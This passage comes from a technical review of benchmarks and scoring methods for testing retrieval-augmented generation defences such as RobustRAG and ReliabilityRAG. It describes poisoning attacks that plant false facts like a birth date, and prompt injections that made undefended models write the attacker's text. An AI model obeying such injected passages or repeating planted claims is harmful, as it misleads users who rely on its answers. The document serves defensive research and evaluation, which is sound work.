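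Out-of-date articles can cause the same wrong answers as a poisoned passage, even when nobody has attacked the system. For the question about the resignation, the search returned mostly articles from 2021, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo", the governor of New York who had resigned that year. Running the test without the corrupted passage reveals such cases.

### Why defence papers use it

RealtimeQA suited the first evaluations of defences because the models of the time couldn't have learned most of the answers. Mistral-7B, for example, answered only 8% of the RobustRAG team's sample without passages. That is about what one would expect, since Kasai and colleagues estimate that 10–12% of the questions don't need recent information. One such question mentions that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer and asks what year the browser first appeared.

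Zhang and colleagues chose RealtimeQA for the same reason. For their set of questions that models can't answer from memory, they took 397 question-answer pairs from RealtimeQA, all dated between 1 October 2023 and 12 January 2024, to make sure the facts would be new to most models.

The quiz format also supplies wrong answers for the attacker to target, because a journalist has already written several for each question that are meant to look plausible. These are usually better than invented targets because they were false in the week of the quiz, although a few may have become true since. Multiple choice also makes a defence easier to certify, since the scorer only has to consider a few possible answers.

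### The end of the updates

*REALTIME QA Datasheet* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023) described the weekly collection as ongoing and named three of its authors as the maintainers. The authors did all the annotation, so the benchmark depended on a few people finding time for it every week.

Sources disagree about when the updates stopped. Shen and colleagues thought that the latest public questions were from 2023, but the dates of Zhang and colleagues' sample show that the collection continued into January 2024. A copy of the archive that the Hugging Face user monsoon-nlp uploaded as *relive-qa* on 18 May 2024 supports the later date. Its folder of past quizzes for 2024 contains only the weeks of 5 and 12 January, and a separate file contains the latest quiz, dated 19 January. The regular updates therefore almost certainly ended with the 19 January batch.

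The archive is still useful. For the weeks of 5 and 12 January, the copy includes the questions, the "none of the above" version and the search results, so an experimenter can rerun the test on articles from the right time. The collection is also much larger than the sample used in defence papers. By June 2023 it contained the 1,470 questions from the live evaluation and another 2,886 Kasai and colleagues had collected from earlier quizzes dating back to January 2020.

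Anyone who wants to publish a corrupted version should check the licence first, because it is listed inconsistently. The datasheet gives it as CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows modified versions under the same terms, but the copy on Hugging Face is labelled MIT, a more permissive software licence. The Stanford AIMS Lab, in an undated catalogue entry titled *RealTime QA*, calls the MIT label unverified and lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too high for the results to separate them.

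### The hundred questions

RobustRAG's repository contains 100 RealtimeQA questions, a little over three weeks' worth. ReliabilityRAG reused them, so the two main evaluations of defences use the same small sample, in which each question is worth one percentage point. If a few questions have bad gold answers or depend on missing options, the same errors will appear in both papers.

Reusing the questions hasn't made the results easier to compare. With Mistral-7B, ten passages and no attack, the RobustRAG team reported 71% accuracy for the keyword version of their defence. Shen and colleagues, also using a Mistral-7B model and ten passages, measured 56% for what should be the same defence. The two teams' results for the undefended system were closer, at 69% and 64% respectively.

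The two teams' different scorers may explain part of the gap. A judge might reject a response that lists several keywords including the right one, whereas a substring match would accept it. The prompts or passages may also have differed. This 15-point gap for one defence is larger than most of the differences between defences that these papers report, so a team that wants to compare a new defence with RobustRAG should rerun RobustRAG with its own prompts, passages and scorer instead of copying the published score.

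### What newer models remember

In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, which has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, could answer RealtimeQA's multiple-choice questions without any passages. They also extended the set from January 2024 to September 2024 to cover months well after the cutoff. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply for questions from around March 2023 onward.

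The drop came about nine months before the reported cutoff. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the effective cutoff may be earlier for some sources than for others. This is plausible, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens, and a model trained soon afterwards will have only the first reports in its training data. An experimenter therefore can't tell which questions a model can answer without retrieval by comparing their dates with the developer's reported cutoff.

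The experiment is good evidence that RealtimeQA questions lose their value as models are retrained, but it covers only one model. Older questions might also be easier for some unrelated reason. Testing models with different cutoffs would rule this out if the drop moved with the cutoff. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned about the events from the news or saw the quiz questions with their answers, which had been public since 2022. This matters little for a corruption test, because the model can answer without the passages in either case.

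The multiple-choice format is a more serious limit. Even on the newest questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense rules some of them out. GPT-3's results in 2022 and 2023 showed that the gap between choosing an answer and writing one can be large. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of RobustRAG's hundred questions GPT-4 Turbo could answer in the free-answer form. It also didn't test any defence, so it doesn't measure how much memory raises robust accuracy.

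However, a fixed set of questions undermines the original reason for using RealtimeQA. All the archived questions are from January 2024 or earlier, so the training data of a model trained on text from 2025 may have covered all of them. For such a model, RealtimeQA has the same weakness as Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and experimenters have to check which questions the model can answer without retrieval before they test a defence. Results on models from before 2025 are less affected, though those on GPT-4 Turbo still have this problem.

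### Benchmarks with invented or renewed questions

Several newer benchmarks are meant to keep their questions more recent than models' training data. They were designed to test retrieval or reasoning, and all of them would need changes to test how systems handle corrupted documents.

Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each and 1,800 news articles about those events. To stop the model from retelling real events under different names, they had it propose several mutually exclusive next events and picked one at random. They also checked the names of people and organisations against Wikipedia. Each question has seven options, including one for "unanswerable". In a check of 350 items, a majority of three annotators agreed with the gold answer 94% of the time.

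A model can't have learned these answers from real news, however recent its training data, so NeoQA solves the memory problem as long as its own text stays out of training sets. Glockner and colleagues release it in encrypted form for this reason. Each question also has five wrong options that an attacker could use as targets. However, about 81% of the test items are unanswerable by design, so a system that always declined to answer would get a high score. A corruption test would have to use only the 1,157 answerable ones.

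Even these would be a poor match for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, because they require the model to combine two facts, often from different articles. One type asks how many days passed between two events. Both defences first have the model answer from each passage separately, and if no passage contains both facts, the right response to every passage is "I don't know". The defence would then fail even without an attack. NeoQA would need simpler questions that several of its articles answer independently, and a search step, since Glockner and colleagues choose the articles for the model. Its licence also forbids sharing modified versions, so a team would need permission to publish altered articles.

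*OKBENCH* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses real news and automates the work that RealtimeQA did by hand. It collects the past day's articles from 29 outlets, then has a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, check the questions and discard unclear ones. A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions and cost about $4.21. Human reviewers judged 92% of 200 sampled questions clear, and every gold answer in a separate sample of 100 matched its source article.

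At that price, a team could make a new set for every model it tests. It would still have to check whether the model can answer the questions without the articles, because some are about old facts. One published example is about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957. The team would also have to publish its questions and articles, as Li and colleagues recommend, since a second run would produce different questions. Scores on different sets wouldn't be directly comparable, so the team would have to rerun the older defences on each new set.

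The larger problem for a corruption test is that each OKBench question comes from a single article. Several outlets may report the same major announcement, but a question about which Cambridge psychiatrist commented on dementia treatments may have only one passage containing the answer. A defence that relies on a majority can't protect that answer. An experimenter would have to search the saved news for other articles supporting each answer and keep only the questions that have several. The free-answer version would also need a list of accepted variants, because it requires a response to match the article's wording apart from capitals and punctuation.

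OKBench also takes its gold answers directly from the news, and the reviewers checked them only against the source article, so if the article is wrong, the gold answer is too. One of the 29 sources is WikiNews, which is written by volunteers, so an attacker could in principle corrupt the benchmark. Checking each answer against a second outlet would reduce this risk and also show which questions have more than one supporting article.

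RT-QA, introduced in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has no fixed answers. It pairs each of its 320 Chinese questions with a short program that visits a website and works out the current answer during the test. One question is whether there are any performances at China's National Centre for the Performing Arts tomorrow. The program found none when it ran on 31 October 2025 and three a day later. The questions cover subjects such as weather, finance and sport. The best models answered only about 46% correctly.

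A model's memory is almost no help with questions like these, but the constant changes make a controlled experiment difficult, because comparing a system before and after an attack requires the same question, answer and uncorrupted passages in both runs. The experimenter would have to save the web pages when the program computes the answer and reuse them in every run. The models in RT-QA also search the web themselves, so the experimenter would need to replace the live search with the saved pages and insert the corrupted passage there.

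Many RT-QA answers also come from one official source, such as a theatre's own calendar or a stock exchange. Other pages may copy the information, but some copies will be out of date, and most could be wrong even without an attack. A defence that gives more weight to authoritative sources would therefore suit RT-QA better than one that counts passages. ReliabilityRAG takes the first approach to a small extent by favouring higher-ranked passages, but only when choosing between equally large sets, so it could still choose several matching outdated copies over the official page.

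## Biography generation: testing and scoring a longer text

The answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and RealtimeQA are usually a few words long, so a corrupted passage either changes the answer or doesn't. A biography contains dozens of claims, and an attacker can falsify one while the rest stay true, which makes the damage hard to score. In one RobustRAG experiment, a false birth date appeared in 86% of the biographies from the undefended system and in none from the defended one, yet the two systems' average scores differed by only 5.6 points out of 100.

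### The people in FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, prompted language models with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name to measure how much of a long generated text is true. Their experiments did not involve an attacker. They chose biographies because the claims in them are specific and mostly not matters of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well, with few contradictions.

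The 183 people in the set come from Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and each had to have a Wikipedia page. They were sampled evenly across categories so that the set would include different nationalities, professions and degrees of fame.

Fame matters a great deal in a corruption test because the model could write famous people's biographies from memory. In this experiment, ChatGPT without a search engine scored about 80% on the people mentioned most often in training text and 16% on the rarest. Obscure people avoid the memory problem, but the web has fewer passages about them, and a defence that relies on agreement between passages needs several. Even PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored only half as high on the least famous people as on the most famous.

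### From a text to a percentage

Marking whole sentences as true or false is too crude. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min and colleagues split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each make one claim. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, first split the text, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. This cost about $4 per biography.

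A biography's score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Suppose a system writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist who won two Nobel Prizes. She was born in Warsaw on 11 January 1990."

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist | supported |
| Marie Curie was a chemist | supported |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | supported |
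| Marie Curie was born on 11 January 1990 | not supported |

Four of the five claims have support, so the biography scores 80%. The system's score is the average over the biographies it writes. If it scores 90% on a second person and refuses to write about a third, its average is 85%. The published percentages imply that irrelevant claims count toward the total number of claims but not as supported ones.

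InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Their biographies averaged 26, 35 and 41 claims, respectively. Two annotators labelled the same biographies for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, the only one of the three systems that used retrieval.

Min and colleagues also automated the process, because human labelling of the 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison would have cost about $26,000. One model splits the text into claims, a retriever finds five Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model labels each one "True" or "False". They report that the automatic scores are within two percentage points of the human ones.

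### The marks that defence papers use instead

The RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG evaluations kept the biography task but replaced the score. Xiang and colleagues sampled 50 people from a set for which they cite FActScore as the source. GPT-4 wrote a reference biography from each person's Wikipedia page, then GPT-3.5 compared the system's biography with the reference and gave it a mark from 0 to 100.

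Shen and colleagues also used 50 people and the same prompt, but they cite a 2016 paper by Rémi Lebret, David Grangier and Michael Auli as the source of the set. That paper is about generating biographical sentences from Wikipedia's fact boxes, and its dataset covers hundreds of thousands of people. Since Shen and colleagues took their RealtimeQA questions from the RobustRAG repository, they may have taken the 50 names from there too and cited the wrong paper. If they did sample from the older dataset, the two evaluations used different people. Publishing the list of names would show which source they used.

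Their marking scheme is more detailed. GPT-4o writes the reference and then grades the system's biography from 0 to 10 on each of three criteria:

- factual accuracy, which covers dates, names and achievements
- relevance and recall, meaning how well the text covers the person's main contributions and life events
- coherence and structure

The mark is the average of the three grades, scaled to 100, so factual accuracy determines only a third of it. A complete, well-organised biography with a false birth date might get 7 for accuracy and 10 for each of the others, for a mark of 90.

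Including recall is sensible when testing defences. FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are right, so a defence that cut every biography to two safe sentences could score 100%. However, a single overall mark doesn't identify which claims are wrong, and neither paper reports checking its biography marks against human graders.

Scores from the two papers also can't be compared directly. With Mistral-7B, ten passages and no attack, the keyword version of RobustRAG scored 64.8 in its own evaluation and 58.6 in the later one. The undefended system scored 78.4 and 72.9 respectively.

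### Why defences lose information in long texts

RobustRAG's keyword version relies on passages sharing the same wording, which is much less likely for a biography than for a short answer such as the name of a mountain. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues had the model list short phrases from each passage and discarded those of one or two words, mainly to limit the computation needed for certification. A remaining phrase is kept if it appears in at least four answers, or in 40% of the informative answers if that is fewer. With ten informative passages about Marie Curie, "Nobel Prize in Physics" would probably be kept, but her mobile X-ray units from the First World War would be dropped if only two passages mentioned them.

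The same rule removes a false birth date that appears in a single answer, as long as at least three answers are informative. The remaining details don't reach the final prompt, so the model has to leave them out or supply them from memory.

The keyword defence lowers scores more for some models than for others. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 with no passages, 64.8 with the defence and 78.4 with undefended retrieval, so the defence kept less than a third of the benefit of retrieval. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, scored 19.6, 62.2 and 71.8 in the same three settings, keeping about four-fifths of the benefit. Its low score without passages may partly reflect refusals, since the models were instructed to say "I don't know" when they weren't confident.

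In the later evaluation, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 with Llama 3.2 3B and no attack, compared with 56 for RobustRAG's keyword version and 72.6 for no defence. Because ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole passages, details found in only one of them can still appear in the biography.

RobustRAG's other version, which adds up next-word probabilities, also avoids the keyword bottleneck, but uncorrupted passages can lead in different directions. After a sentence about Curie's birth, one passage may continue with her education and another with her marriage. No next word then has a clear lead, so the system uses the model's own choice. Xiang and colleagues tested two settings for how large the lead must be. With Mistral-7B, the lenient setting scored 71.2 and the strict one 63.4. The strict setting relies more on the model's memory but has a higher certified score.

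Longer texts also make ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check less reliable. Shen and colleagues note that such detectors are usually trained on pairs of sentences and may struggle with several paragraphs. Even a perfect detector could miss some false claims. A false birth date contradicts the true date in many other passages, but an invented minor award may contradict nothing, because no other passage discusses it. The corrupted passage would then stay in the selected set, and the model would receive it in full. Good results against a planted birth date are therefore weak evidence that ReliabilityRAG can handle false claims that appear in only one passage.

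### How far the marks register an attack

In Xiang and colleagues' poisoning test, the corrupted passage gave the same birth date, 11 January 1990, for all fifty people. The prompt injection was an instruction to write a line of vague praise. The table shows the results for the undefended system with ten passages, one of them corrupted. The attack success rate is the share of biographies that contained the planted words.

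| Model | Mark, no passages | Mark, no attack | Mark, poisoned passage | Attack success rate, poisoned passage | Mark, prompt injection | Attack success rate, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 78.4 | 56.0 | 86% | 29.0 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6 | 71.8 | 42.4 | 44% | 18.2 | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.6 | 76.6 | 43.0 | 56% | 17.2 | 90% |

Scores fall under poisoning, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often the false date appeared. Mistral-7B repeated the false date most often and lost the fewest points, 22.4, while Llama 2 lost 29.4 and GPT-3.5 lost 33.6. The attack may have made the other two models write shorter biographies or refuse more often. They may also have given the date in a form that the search for the planted words missed, such as "(January 11, 1990)" instead of "born on January 11, 1990". The averages don't show which of these happened.

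Both versions of RobustRAG had an attack success rate of zero in every biography test. With Mistral-7B and a poisoned passage, the keyword version scored 61.6 and the undefended system scored 56.0, even though the undefended system repeated the false date in 86% of biographies and the keyword version never did. This difference matters most to a reader, but it barely affects the scores because the keyword version loses almost as many points through missing detail as the undefended system loses through the attack.

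Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a false answer and supporting text for each person. The next table gives their scores with ten passages. "First" and "last" refer to the corrupted passage's position in the list. The RobustRAG rows are for the keyword version.

| Model | Defence | No attack | Poisoned, first | Poisoned, last | Injection, first | Injection, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
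| Mistral-7B | none | 72.9 | 64.1 | 46.1 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 58.6 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 73.5 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 72.6 | 63.6 | 36.5 | 65.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG | 56.0 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 73.0 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
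| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

A successful prompt injection is easy to see in these scores. With the injection in last place, undefended GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 to 9.8, presumably because it gave the attacker's text instead of a biography. ReliabilityRAG still scored 79, strong evidence that it blocks this attack.

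Poisoning is harder to judge because different kinds of damage can produce the same average score. With the poisoned passage in last place, undefended GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 to 72.9. The average grade for factual accuracy could have fallen by 2.4 points out of 10 while the other two grades held steady, which would mislead most readers slightly. Or five of the fifty biographies could have become worthless while the rest were unaffected, which would mislead a few readers completely.

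The undefended system also scores higher than RobustRAG under the same attack, 72.9 to 64.8. Judging by the marks alone, using no defence would be better than using RobustRAG. That might be true if GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the false text, but Shen and colleagues report no attack success rate alongside the biography marks, so readers can't tell whether it did.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG sometimes scored higher under attack. With GPT-4o-mini and fifty passages, InstructRAG rose from 74.7 with no attack to 82.9 with a poisoned passage in the middle of the list. No system in the evaluation scored higher than 82.9 without an attack. AstuteRAG rose from 73.3 to 80.8 in the same test, and both methods also improved under poisoning when given ten passages. Neither improved with the two smaller models.

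These gains may come from how the passages were made. The honest passages were search-result snippets, which often break off mid-sentence, whereas GPT-4o wrote the poisoned ones as continuous text after seeing the honest documents. If a poisoned passage contained many true details around its false claim, it could make the biography more complete but less truthful, and two of the three grades might go up.

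### Faults in claim-based scoring

Returning to FActScore would show which claims are false, but its overall percentage would obscure a single planted claim even more than the judges' marks do. One false claim lowers the score by 3.8 points in a biography of 26 claims and by 2.4 points in one of 41. If 86% of biographies contained one false claim among 35, the average would fall by about 2.5 points, compared with the 22.4 points Mistral-7B lost under the judge. A planted claim would also be hard to distinguish in the total because about 12 of PerplexityAI's 41 claims were unsupported or irrelevant even without an attack.

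The formula gives every claim equal weight, so padding can raise the score. A biography with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95%. Adding 20 trivial supported claims, such as that Curie was a person and that she had a career, raises it to 97.5% without making the biography more useful. A short text limited to the best-known facts will also usually score higher than a full one. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography are less likely to be right, so stopping early tends to raise the score.

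People who share a name cause a different error. The prompt contains only a name, and "Clay Matthews" fits more than one American football player. If a biography combines two of their careers, every claim in it could be true of one man or the other. A scorer that searches all of Wikipedia might accept every claim, although the person described doesn't exist. A scorer that uses only one man's page would reject the other's achievements, even if the retrieved passages supported them. Shared names can also affect the attack test, because uncorrupted passages about two people give different birth dates and ReliabilityRAG may discard half of them as contradictory. Adding a profession or birth year to the prompt would prevent most of these errors.

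The score also depends on what Wikipedia contains. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported:

| Reason for the label | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim | 13 |
| The claim conflicted with the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention it | 7 |
| The claim was subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
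| The claim was irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

Fewer than half of the claims contradicted a particular sentence. This matters when a RAG system takes its passages from the web, because it can lose points for correctly reporting something that Wikipedia leaves out. If an attacker can edit Wikipedia and the scorer uses the live site, the scorer may instead give credit for a planted claim because the edited page supports it. Scoring against a copy of Wikipedia saved before the attack avoids this.

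Another weakness of the original scorer is that it relied on commercial OpenAI models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced these with models that anyone can download. It kept the same formula, so padding, shared names and gaps in Wikipedia still affect the scores.

The scores depend on which model checks the claims. In one test, four open models checked claims that human annotators had already labelled. Google's Gemma came closest to the human scores overall, giving InstructGPT 48.8%, ChatGPT 60.0% and PerplexityAI 67.3%, against human scores of 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. The gap between the worst and best systems was 29 points in the human scores but 18.5 in Gemma's. Three of the four checkers underrated PerplexityAI, the system that used search, while the fourth, Olmo, overrated all three systems by at least 10 points. A comparison between a system that uses retrieved passages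 and one that falls back on memory could therefore be biased.

Lage and Ostermann recommend Olmo for splitting the text and Gemma for checking the claims. This combination ranked ten language models in the same order as the original ChatGPT-based scorer, but gave much lower scores. GPT-4, for example, got 50.1% instead of 73.1%. A second version of the original scorer gave GPT-4 59.9%, half a point below ChatGPT. The scores are therefore useful for ranking systems under one scorer, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which scorer produced it. Gemma's errors of roughly 2 to 6 points are also about as large as the effect of a planted claim, or larger, although some of the error should cancel out when the same scorer marks a system's biographies before and after an attack.

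### Combining a score with a check for the planted claim

A biography test needs one measure of whether the falsehood appears in the biography and another of how much of the text is still accurate. Suppose a system's biography of Marie Curie contains 36 claims before an attack, 30 of them supported. The table shows three possible outcomes when a corrupted passage gives a false birth date.

| Response under attack | Claims | Supported claims | Share supported | States the false date |
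|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same biography with the false date in place of the true one | 36 | 29 | 81% | yes |
| Short biography with no birth date | 12 | 11 | 92% | no |
| Same biography as before the attack | 36 | 30 | 83% | no |

The third response is the best, but the short biography has the highest share of supported claims, and the third response and the one with the false date differ by only two or three points on that measure. Checking for the false date distinguishes those two, and counting the supported claims shows how much content the short biography has lost.

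The experimenter should choose the planted claim before the test and record the true fact it replaces. The claim should be plausible for the person described. Curie died in 1934, so a model could reject a birth date in 1990 without help from the defence, and the attack would look weaker than it is.

An LLM judge can then check whether each biography states the planted claim as fact. Searching for the exact words takes less compute, but it misses other wordings and wrongly counts biographies that mention the false date to correct it. A sound judge should find the planted claim in almost none of the biographies written without an attack, and in nearly all of a small test batch where the experimenter has inserted it by hand.

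Evaluators should exclude the planted claim and anything derived from it, such as a false age, from the claim-level score, and report both the share and the number of the remaining claims that have support. They should count derived errors separately, because one false date can make several later sentences wrong. They should also report refusals separately, because FActScore leaves them out and an attack that stops the system from answering would otherwise seem harmless.

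Finally, the judge should record whether each biography gives the true fact, the false one, both or neither. RobustRAG's attack success rate of zero means only that the planted words never appeared. The keyword version discards phrases that appear in too few passages, so some of its biographies may have left out the birth date.

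## Preparing the passages and measuring performance before any attack

Before inserting a corrupted passage, the experimenter has to collect uncorrupted passages and measure how well the system answers with them and with no passages. This preparation largely determines what the experimenter can conclude from the test.

### Choosing and saving the passages

The passages can come from a fixed corpus or a live web search. A fixed corpus gives every team the same texts. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which studied how retrieval affects answers when nobody is attacking, split the 6 million articles in a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia into 20 million pieces. Another team can run a different retriever over the same pieces and attribute any change in the results to the retriever. A fixed corpus also lets a team test the whole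 attack by adding a planted text and running the search again, which it couldn't responsibly do with Google's index.

A 2024 copy of Wikipedia contradicts some of the older gold answers in Natural Questions. On those questions, a model is marked correct if it gives the old answer without passages, and wrong if it gives the newer answer from the passages, so retrieval appears to reduce accuracy. Using an older copy, such as the December 2018 one that Lee and colleagues used, largely avoids this problem.

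A live search is closer to how products such as AI Overviews work. The web is also more likely than Wikipedia to state a fact several times. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need this repetition, and both evaluations used Google Search. But search results change from week to week, and a new search for an old RealtimeQA question may return news from the wrong week. A search for a well-known benchmark question can also return a page that lists the question with its answer, so the experimenter should remove such pages, as Joshi and colleagues did with trivia sites.

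Someone who uses a live search must also choose between snippets and full pages. Shen and colleagues used the snippets on the first page of results. Snippets take little compute to process, but the search engine often cuts them off, so a snippet may omit an answer that is on the page. Full pages would recover many of these answers, but most systems would have to split them into pieces, and pieces of the same page aren't independent. If the retriever picks three pieces of a page that an attacker controls, k' is three, and a defence that counts passages counts that page three times. Keeping only the best piece of each page avoids this.

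Search engines rank pages, so their order may not suit the snippets. Shen and colleagues therefore reordered the snippets with mxbai-rerank-large-v2, a model that scores how well a text fits a query. Reranking moves useful passages up the list, so more of them reach the top k. It may also weaken ReliabilityRAG's assumption that attackers can't easily reach the top places. A reranker that scores only the text lacks a search engine's defences against manipulation, so a passage written to fit the question might rise from the bottom of the results to the top. The ReliabilityRAG experiments don't test this, because Shen and colleagues put the corrupted passage at chosen positions. Reranking it with the other passages would show where it ends up.

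The best number of passages depends on the model. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number from 2 to 20, with one passage corrupted, RobustRAG's benign and certified accuracy both improved, though the gains were smaller above 10 because lower-ranked passages add little new information. Cao and colleagues found that average accuracy generally kept rising for most models as the number of passages increased from 5 to 100. In the ReliabilityRAG evaluation, going from 10 to 50 passages raised undefended Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.2% to 60.8% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 58.4% to 55%.

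A larger k also makes the same attack weaker, since one corrupted passage is 10% of the retrieved passages at k = 10 but only 2% at k = 50. Robust accuracy at these two settings is therefore comparable only if the attacker corrupts the same share of passages. Defences that read each passage separately also take longer. With ten passages, RobustRAG needed 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as the undefended system. Ten is a sensible default, mainly because both evaluations report results for it.

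Whatever the source, the experimenter should save the text of every passage, its position in the search results, its URL and the date of the search, and publish them where copyright allows. A list of URLs isn't enough because pages change. With saved passages, another team can test a new defence on identical input, and the attacked and unattacked runs differ only in what the attacker did.

### How many passages contain the answer

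Shen and colleagues found that 26% of passages contained the answer for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. At k = 10, that is about 2.6, 3.1 and 1.9 such passages per question.

Each inserted passage also displaces an uncorrupted one. The table shows how many useful passages would remain on average if the displaced passages were as likely to be useful as the others.

| Corrupted passages out of ten | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
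|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Two corrupted passages outnumber the useful ones on TriviaQA and nearly equal them on RealtimeQA, while three outnumber them on all three datasets. Inserted passages probably displace slightly fewer useful ones than estimated here, because reranking puts useful passages near the top and an inserted passage usually pushes out the last one. Even if they displaced none, three corrupted passages would still outnumber the useful ones on RealtimeQA and TriviaQA and roughly equal them on Natural Questions.

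A method that relies only on the passages cannot be expected to answer correctly in these conditions. A low score with three corrupted passages may therefore reflect the search results more than the defence. The averages also hide large differences between questions. If a question has one useful passage, a single corrupted passage produces a tie, and if it has none, the system can only answer from memory.

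In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) found a similarly low share of passages containing the right answer. They collected ten passages from Google for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ (a biomedical set) and PopQA (a set about less well-known subjects). About 70% of the passages didn't directly contain the right answer.

These word-for-word counts are approximate and probably furthest below the true number on Natural Questions, which has the shortest lists of accepted answers. An experimenter who uses RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG can get a better count with almost no extra work, since both defences already prompt the model to answer from each passage separately. Scoring those answers against the gold answer shows how many passages lead this model to the right response.

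ReliabilityRAG's theoretical guarantee requires more useful passages than these sets usually provide. Shen and colleagues assume in their proof that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the relevant passages, so tolerating one corrupted passage requires at least four honest relevant ones. They also simulated the filter with ten relevant passages, assuming that the contradiction detector wrongly reports contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and misses 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of selecting a corrupted passage stayed near zero until the attacker controlled about three of the ten. The other seven were all honest and relevant, more than twice the average number of answer-bearing passages in any of the three sets.

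### Replacing the passages that lack the answer

To test several corrupted passages at once, Shen and colleagues made "cleaned" versions of the three question sets. They replaced each passage that lacked a gold answer with a GPT-4o paraphrase of one that contained it, cycling through the useful passages. If a question had three useful passages out of ten, the cleaned list contained four versions of one and three of each of the other two. They then turned up to four of the ten passages into prompt injections, starting from the bottom of the list.

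With four corrupted passages on RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered about 52% of the questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and about 26% with the keyword version of RobustRAG. This is probably because the two methods count answers differently. Suppose all ten passages produce an answer, six of them right and four giving the same false one. RobustRAG's keyword threshold is then two, so both answers pass and the model has to choose between them in the final call. ReliabilityRAG keeps only the six passages that gave the right answer. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds make RobustRAG more robust to several corrupted passages but slightly reduce its benign accuracy, so a version tuned for this attack might have done better.

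The cleaned sets separate the effect of the attack from that of poor search results, but they also favour methods that rely on a majority. In the example with three useful passages, four corrupted ones would normally outnumber them. After cleaning, there are six uncorrupted passages and four corrupted ones, although the six come from at most three sources. Paraphrases of one text also tend to produce the same answer in similar words, so the contradiction detector makes fewer mistakes and the keyword counts are higher.

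Cleaning also removes legitimate disagreement between passages. For the question about the first Harry Potter film, a passage that gives the date of the London premiere doesn't contain the gold answer, so a paraphrase of a passage about the cinema release would replace it. Cleaning also copies passages that contain the gold answer only by accident. The results are best read as showing how each defence performs when the passages strongly support one answer. Since both defences rely on agreement among passages, the comparison between them is more informative than either score alone.

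Wang and colleagues used a simpler approach that needs no artificial passages. They grouped questions by the share of passages containing the answer and reported accuracy for each group. An experimenter testing corruption could report accuracy separately for questions with more useful passages than corrupted ones. But these questions are probably about better-known facts, so the model is more likely to answer them correctly without the passages.

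### What the model can answer without passages

Closed-book accuracy, measured without passages, shows how many correct answers the model's memory alone could explain. With RobustRAG's keyword version and ten uncorrupted passages, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 71% on RealtimeQA, compared with 8% closed-book, and 61% on Natural Questions, compared with 30%. The passages must therefore account for at least 63 of the correct answers on the 100 RealtimeQA questions, but possibly as few as 31 on the 100 from Natural Questions.

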